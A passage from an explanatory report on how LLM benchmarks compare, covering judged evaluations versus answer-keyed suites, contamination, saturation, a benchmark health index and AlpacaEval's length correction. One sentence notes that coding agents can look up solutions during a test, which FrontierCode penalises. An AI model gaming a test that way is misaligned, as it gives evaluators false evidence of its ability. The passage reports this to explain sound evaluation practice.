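3. Compare the new benchmark's correlation with those of other benchmarks against the same standard. Count it as agreeing if it is no more than one standard deviation below their average.
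4. Report agreement separately for groups of neighbouring models, such as 5, 10 and 20.

Suppose other benchmarks' correlations with the combined standard average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new benchmark with a correlation of 0.63 would pass, and one with 0.55 would fail. Using the first three recommendations together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

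The third step compares benchmarks with each other, so a benchmark with a low correlation can pass if the others' correlations are also low. In the first step, a standard that mixes suites with judged evaluations would hide any difference between the two. A researcher who wants to know whether they agree would do better to build a separate standard from each, then test every benchmark against both.

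### Variants of one model

Checkpoints are harder to compare because they are alike in most respects. Feuer and colleagues studied this problem with SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with answer keys.

They started with versions of Llama 3 8B that had learned from three different sets of conversations. They then gave each one further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. These are the scores before and after DPO:

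| Conversations used | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised every Arena-Hard score and more than doubled two of them, while every knowledge score fell by one or two points. The knowledge scores have a margin of error of 0.5 points, so the losses are small but probably real. Safety clearly improved only for the Magpie model. The margins of error for instruction following are about 3.5 points, too wide to show whether those scores changed.

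The two methods' rankings differ even more for the three models before DPO. The Tulu model came first on all three parts of SOS-Bench and last on Arena-Hard. The Magpie model came first on Arena-Hard but last on two of those parts, instruction following and safety.

Feuer and colleagues also compared five ways of training the UltraChat model on preferences. Arena-Hard ranked the five in nearly the opposite order to both the knowledge tests and the instruction-following tests, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9 in each case. With only five methods, a correlation this strong can arise by chance, and many of the differences in score were small.

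The abstract of their paper goes too far when it states that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with knowledge, instruction following and safety, because LiveBench and Arena-Hard correlate strongly across models of widely different quality. The claim fits these variants of an 8-billion-parameter model much better, but the results do not prove that Arena-Hard ranked them wrongly. DPO may have made the answers more useful in conversation, and a developer of a chat product might accept a one-point drop in the knowledge score in return.

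Judged evaluations can also disagree with each other about variants. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares nine DPO settings for Llama models of three sizes, using four chat evaluations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average Spearman correlation between the chat evaluations was 0.32, but without AlpacaEval it was 0.92. Four evaluations make six pairs, three of which include AlpacaEval. For the averages to come out this way, AlpacaEval's mean correlation with the other three must have been about −0.28:

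$$\frac{6 \times 0.32 - 3 \times 0.92}{3} = -0.28$$

A team that chose its settings using only AlpacaEval would probably have chosen different ones using any of the other three evaluations. Leaving out AlpacaEval made much less difference at the two smaller sizes.

### Why rankings agree

The simplest explanation for agreement between the two methods is that some models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research group, compared benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with medians of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, AlpacaEval's tau of 0.63 with the Open LLM Leaderboard corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.82. A judged evaluation and a suite can therefore agree at least as well as two typical benchmarks, although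 the two studies used different models.

Epoch AI warns that the age of the models affects these figures. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two correctly, which raises the correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

General ability affects some tasks more than others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between two of HELM's sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but only 0.12 between GSM8K and the film reviews in IMDB. Results from two HELM scenarios can therefore agree less with each other than HELM's overall score agreed with Arena-Hard's.

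Rankings can also agree because the tests share a format. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found that correlations between scores were uniformly high, partly because of features such as question format. Two multiple-choice tests may rank models similarly because both reward skill at multiple choice. A suite and a judged evaluation have less format in common, so some of the difference between their rankings may come from format rather than from the judge.

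### Why rankings disagree

Benchmarks may rank models differently because some models have had more practice for a particular test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released. It rose to 0.76 when the researchers trained every model on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

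The effect was large for the two mathematics benchmarks. Although both test similar skills, the tau between their rankings was only 0.55 before the extra training, and it rose to 0.84 afterward. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) later brought the rankings on the same two benchmarks closer together with a method that needs no practice questions. After equal training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the 61 models' scores.

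All 24 benchmarks have answer keys, so the experiment cannot show whether equal preparation would make a suite's rankings agree more closely with a judge's. But unequal preparation fits the SOS-Bench results well. Feuer and colleagues' DPO training used UltraFeedback, a set of GPT-4 preferences, and a version of GPT-4 then judged the models on Arena-Hard, so the training was close to practice for that test. A developer who plans to use a model without further training still needs the released model's score, whatever the reason for it.

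Style is another likely cause, because presentation can change a judge's verdict but has little effect on scoring with an answer key. If human voters favor the same styles as the judges, this would also help explain why Arena-Hard agreed with Chatbot Arena better than with either suite. But differences in answer quality would produce the same pattern if voters and judges both favored helpful explanations that an answer key can't credit. The correlations alone are not enough to tell whether style or quality is responsible.

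Differences in subject matter seem less important, at least for the judge's rankings. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's mostly technical prompts with questions from general forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of their models barely changed. Changing the reference model or the judge's instructions had a larger effect. However, they used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and Gao and colleagues found that its agreement with Chatbot Arena depended on the set of prompts.

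Small samples of models cannot explain all the disagreement either. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used data on 4,364 models to compare average scores on five tests with rankings by reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Among models above size cutoffs of 13, 30 or 70 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation was only 0.04 to 0.37. These numbers may not carry over to AlpacaEval, because reward models do not compare answers with those of a reference model, and the lowest figures all came from one reward model.

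The researchers then weighted each question separately to reproduce the reward models' rankings of smaller models. When they applied these weights to larger models, the correlations rose to between 0.33 and 0.73. The suite's results therefore contained a good deal of information about preferences that was lost in a plain average. Even using only the most relevant of the 52 tasks gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.54, better than averaging them all in nearly every case.

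Most developers could not copy the full method, because it worked best with about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues found that 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but they had no way to identify those models in advance.

A much simpler combination, the average of each model's ranks on AlpacaEval and IFEval, may work nearly as well. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.746 with Chatbot Arena's, far below the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues had found for 38 earlier models. Averaging in the IFEval ranks raised the correlation to 0.925. The size of the improvement is uncertain with only 23 models, but IFEval needs no judge and the averaging takes only a few minutes.

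## Reviews of benchmark practice and the record of use by developers

HELM and AlpacaEval share many of their weaknesses with hundreds of other benchmarks. A team led by the University of Oxford reviewed 445 of them to see how common these weaknesses are. Other evidence comes from what happened once developers relied on the scores, including a large reshuffle of AlpacaEval's leaderboard in 2024.

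### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced them to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A group of 29 experts then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one, and answered the same list of questions about each. For the 46 papers that were reviewed twice, agreement between the two reviews, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, so the percentages below are approximate.

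Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without them, readers may not realize that a two-point lead on 500 questions could easily be due to chance.

The reviewers also found that 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Most of the weaknesses they found affect both suites and judged evaluations:

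| Weakness | Share of benchmarks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84% | Both, though AlpacaEval's software reports a standard error |
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 22% | Both |
| Contested definition | 48% of those with one | Both, including any judge's verdict on which answer is "better" |
| Questions reused from earlier sources | About 40% | Both: HELM's core scenarios are existing datasets, and AlpacaEval's instructions come from five public sets |
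| Strict output format | 21% | Mainly suites |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 47% | Both, though AlpacaEval's developers compared it with human preferences |

These figures describe the field as a whole, not HELM or AlpacaEval specifically. The review's search did not cover the journal that published HELM's paper, or benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least some of their scores and only 17% used a judge, so the review is mostly about tests with answer keys.

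The team makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep other skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have already seen the questions.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the models' errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

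The third recommendation matters for AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Students take it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. The second recommendation is especially hard to follow in a judged evaluation, because the judge's single preference combines correctness, completeness and style.

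### Whether high scores carry over to real work

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores are a poor measure of general ability, partly because companies design and train their models to score well. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. The objection applies to both methods, since a company can train a model for a judge's preferences as well as for a suite of tasks.

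Fodor also points out that few benchmark makers have shown that a high score correlates with success at useful work. In interviews with 19 analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions, most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks. This criticism too applies to both methods, although AlpacaEval's instructions are similar to ordinary requests to a chatbot.

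A third objection, mainly to suites, is that a problem that requires deep understanding from a person may not require it from a machine, as chess programs showed. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, checks only the final numerical answer, so Fodor argues that a model could score well without sound reasoning. For judged evaluations, Fodor notes that giving the same answer to every instruction fooled judges as advanced as GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

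The best reply is that both the models and the tests have changed since then. Much of Fodor's evidence of unreliable reasoning comes from GPT-3, GPT-4 and early versions of ChatGPT. Some newer tests are much closer to real work. For example, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, uses FrontierCode 2.0, in which models make changes to real open-source projects and are graded on whether a maintainer would accept them.

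Memorisation also cannot easily explain results on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems with unpublished solutions. When its second version came out, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts. A correct answer may be useful even if the model reached it differently from how a physicist would.

This reply is convincing for tests that resemble real jobs, but much less so for multiple-choice exams. It also does not show how well a score predicts results on a developer's own work. FrontierCode's 132 tasks come from other people's projects, and a company's private code may be organised very differently.

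### Test questions in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. If a model can solve a share *a* of the questions and has memorised a random share *c*, its expected score is

$$a + c(1-a)$$

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 20% will score about 68%. It will appear better than an uncontaminated model that can solve 65%.

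Fodor reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions in SciEval, a set of science questions, when they came from fixed public data, but only 26% when software generated new ones. Some of this drop may be because the new questions were harder. Memorising exact answers is only part of the problem, because a model can also learn the usual form of a benchmark's questions and do better on new ones of the same kind.

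Companies that run benchmarks now plan for contamination. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its Intelligence Index that depends on private test data, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. It later removed 600 questions from its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, because an earlier version had made them public. These precautions do not prove that any particular model had an unfair advantage. Coding agents can also find an answer during the test itself, so FrontierCode gives a score of zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution.

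Contamination affects the two methods differently. In a suite with a public answer key, a model can memorise the correct answers. AlpacaEval has no key, but its 805 instructions are public, so a developer could generate many answers to each one, use the judge to pick the best and train the model on those. Keeping the instructions private would prevent this, but it would also stop developers from running the test themselves, and being able to do so is one of AlpacaEval's main attractions.

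### Scores too close to the top

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science test, from its index for this reason in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June. Scores of 94% and 96% on GPQA Diamond differ by only about four questions, which a few errors in the answer key could account for.

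One of the five scenarios in HELM Capabilities is a larger version of GPQA, so it has probably also lost much of its ability to separate the best models.

Replacing saturated tests lets evaluators tell models apart again, but the new scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. VentureBeat reported that the top scores on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 73 to 50 or below with version 4.0, although the models had not become worse. Raschka, who uses the index in a public gallery of model designs, warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

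A judged evaluation can also saturate if the leading models beat the reference model almost every time, as GPT-4 did on the first version of AlpacaEval.

### A health score for benchmarks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, tried to measure how useful individual benchmarks still are. They collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and kept 158 of the 416 benchmarks they found. Each benchmark gets three scores from 0 to 1:

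- **Discrimination** combines the share of model pairs whose scores clearly differ with the spread of the middle 80% of scores.
- **Anti-saturation** measures how far scores are from the maximum, with more weight on stronger models and a small adjustment for how fast scores are rising.
- **Impact** measures how widely model makers report the benchmark, again with more weight on stronger models.

The overall index is a weighted average:

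$$\text{BHI} = 0.326\,S_{\text{disc}} + 0.357\,S_{\text{anti-sat}} + 0.316\,S_{\text{impact}}$$

| Benchmark | Rank | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| GDPval-AA | 43 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K | 140 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

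A benchmark can rank well without separating the best models. Top models already score near the maximum on AIME 2025, but it ranks 16th because it still separates weaker models and many companies report scores on it.

The discrimination score can also count a chance difference as a real one. It includes any gap between two models that exceeds 2% of the range of scores. If scores range from 20% to 80%, a gap of 1.3 points is enough, although on a 500-question test each score could have a standard error of about 2 points. A more basic problem is that the index does not measure validity. A test with many wrong answers in its key could still spread models out and get a good discrimination score.

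The saturation criticism applies mainly to suites, whose scores usually have a fixed maximum. GDPval-AA instead uses ratings with no upper limit, which come from judges that compare models' work. For such benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues count the best result so far as 80 out of 100. A judged rating therefore always appears to have room to rise, even if the judge can no longer tell the best models apart.

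### What happened when AlpacaEval corrected for length

Developers used AlpacaEval, which had a known bias, and the correction for answer length in March 2024 moved some models a long way on its leaderboard. The reference model's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's Mistral-based model | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
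| Contextual AI's Mistral-based model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |
| PairRM version of Yi-34B | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | Down 8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | Down 12 |

The first three are open models tuned on preference data with help from PairRM, a small model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained this way lost the most, while proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained. Makers of open models had reason to seek a high rank on AlpacaEval, and longer answers were an easy way to get one. The researchers therefore considered the changes consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

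That claim is cautious, and other explanations are possible. Training on human preferences can make answers longer even if developers ignore AlpacaEval, because annotators tend to prefer longer answers. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, human annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. A rule that always picked the longest answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, almost as often as a single annotator did (65.7%).

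Proprietary models may also have given shorter answers for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard. Their makers pay for the computing power needed to generate each word, and many of their customers want quick replies. The correction may have penalized some open models too much, if their longer answers were more complete.

Guanaco-13B shows why changes in rank are weak evidence of exploitation. It dropped 12 places, more than any of the three PairRM models, but its answers were shorter than the reference model's and its makers had trained it on example conversations, not preferences. Its win rate fell by only half a point. It lost so many places mainly because many models near the bottom had similar scores and some of them fared better under the correction.

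The changes show that the raw ranking favoured models with long answers, but not that anyone lengthened answers on purpose. Comparing a company's models from before and after it started using AlpacaEval would be better evidence of intent. The raw ranking was misleading for a developer choosing a model in early 2024, whether or not anyone had lengthened answers deliberately.

Chatbot Arena, where people vote in place of an automated judge, provides a clearer case of deliberate tuning. In April 2025 the site's operators said that Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They changed their policies and added the publicly released version of the model. Using human voters therefore does not remove the incentive to tune for the ranking.

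### HELM and AlpacaEval in late 2026

Neither leaderboard is now a good place to look for new models. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will maintain the software as time permits but will add no new features and no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The existing code and results will stay available.

Stanford gives no reason for the policy change. It cites a lack of capacity for its decision to stop supporting research collaborations, so limited staff time may partly explain the change. Updates to the older suites had already stopped. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the original suite had its last release in November 2023 and HELM Lite in January 2025.

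Developers can still run HELM on new models, and its maintainers accept contributions that add notable models or scenarios. But they warn in their policy that parts of HELM may break as companies change or withdraw the services it relies on, so developers should test a scenario before trusting its results.

AlpacaEval appears to be inactive too. OpenTrain AI, which tracks research software, found on 2 August 2026 that the project's code repository had not changed since 9 August 2025. Contributors add models through that repository, so the official leaderboard probably gained no models in that time. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists AlpacaEval 2.0 scores for only four models. A team with a working judge can still use the software to compare its own checkpoints.

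### What judges score in a current index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines features of both methods. Like HELM, it runs every model on the same set of tests under the same conditions, but it uses judges much more. Version 5.0.1 has nine parts:

| Part | Weight | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Judges check a list of criteria and compare pairs of models' work |
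| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes) | 15% | Test programs, plus a judge with a list of criteria |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | A judge compares the answer with a key |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard exam questions) | 10% | A judge compares the answer with a key |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | A judge checks a list of criteria |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | Test programs |
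| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computing tasks) | 10% | Test programs |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 10% | A grading server |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software tasks) | 5% | Programs check the result |

Judges do at least some of the scoring on tests that make up 60% of the index, but for 25 of those 60 points they only check answers against a key. Only AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, has judges compare models' work in pairs. They compare submissions from different models with each other, rather than using a single reference model as AlpacaEval does.

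The index therefore limits how much a judge's taste can affect the total. Artificial Analysis converts a model's AA-Briefcase rating to a score from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{\text{rating} - 500}{2000}$$

If attractive formatting raised a model's overall rating by 100 points, this score would rise by 0.05. Because the score has a weight of 15%, the model would gain 0.75 points on the 100-point index. This small gain could change the order of two closely matched models.

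AA-Briefcase draws its judges from panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge from the panel makes each decision, and the company spreads the decisions evenly across the panel. As with the three judges in HELM Capabilities, this reduces favouritism towards related models but not biases that all the judges share.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its judge models in August, scores rose slightly and the overall rankings stayed largely the same. Rankings on a single test could still change more than the overall ranking does.

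The company also publishes margins of error for its ratings, which most of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review lacked. In one ranking on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its high setting is rated 1676 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1672, each with a margin of 10 to 12 points. The four-point gap is smaller than either margin, so it gives a developer no good reason to choose one model over the other.

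### What model makers report

In their own reports, companies rely mostly on tests with correct answers. Zhu and colleagues' data give the number of models, out of 117, with a published score on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Models with a score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61 | Competition mathematics |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | Very hard exam questions |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | Knowledge and reasoning |
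| BrowseComp | 36 | Finding facts on the web |
| SimpleQA | 27 | Short factual questions |
| GDPval-AA | 9 | Professional tasks, with judges comparing the results |

The first five benchmarks have answer keys, although a judge may check whether a written answer matches the key. GDPval-AA is the only one here that ranks models by a judge's preferences. Its count may understate current use, because the data end in April 2026 and the benchmark is newer than most of the others.

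These reports still have the problem that led to HELM. Each company chooses which tests to publish and how to run them, and even AIME 2025 has scores for only about half of the models. An independent index avoids much of this problem because one organization runs all the tests, but Artificial Analysis's index is mainly in English and gives a quarter of its weight to coding, so it may be a poor match for a customer service product in another language.
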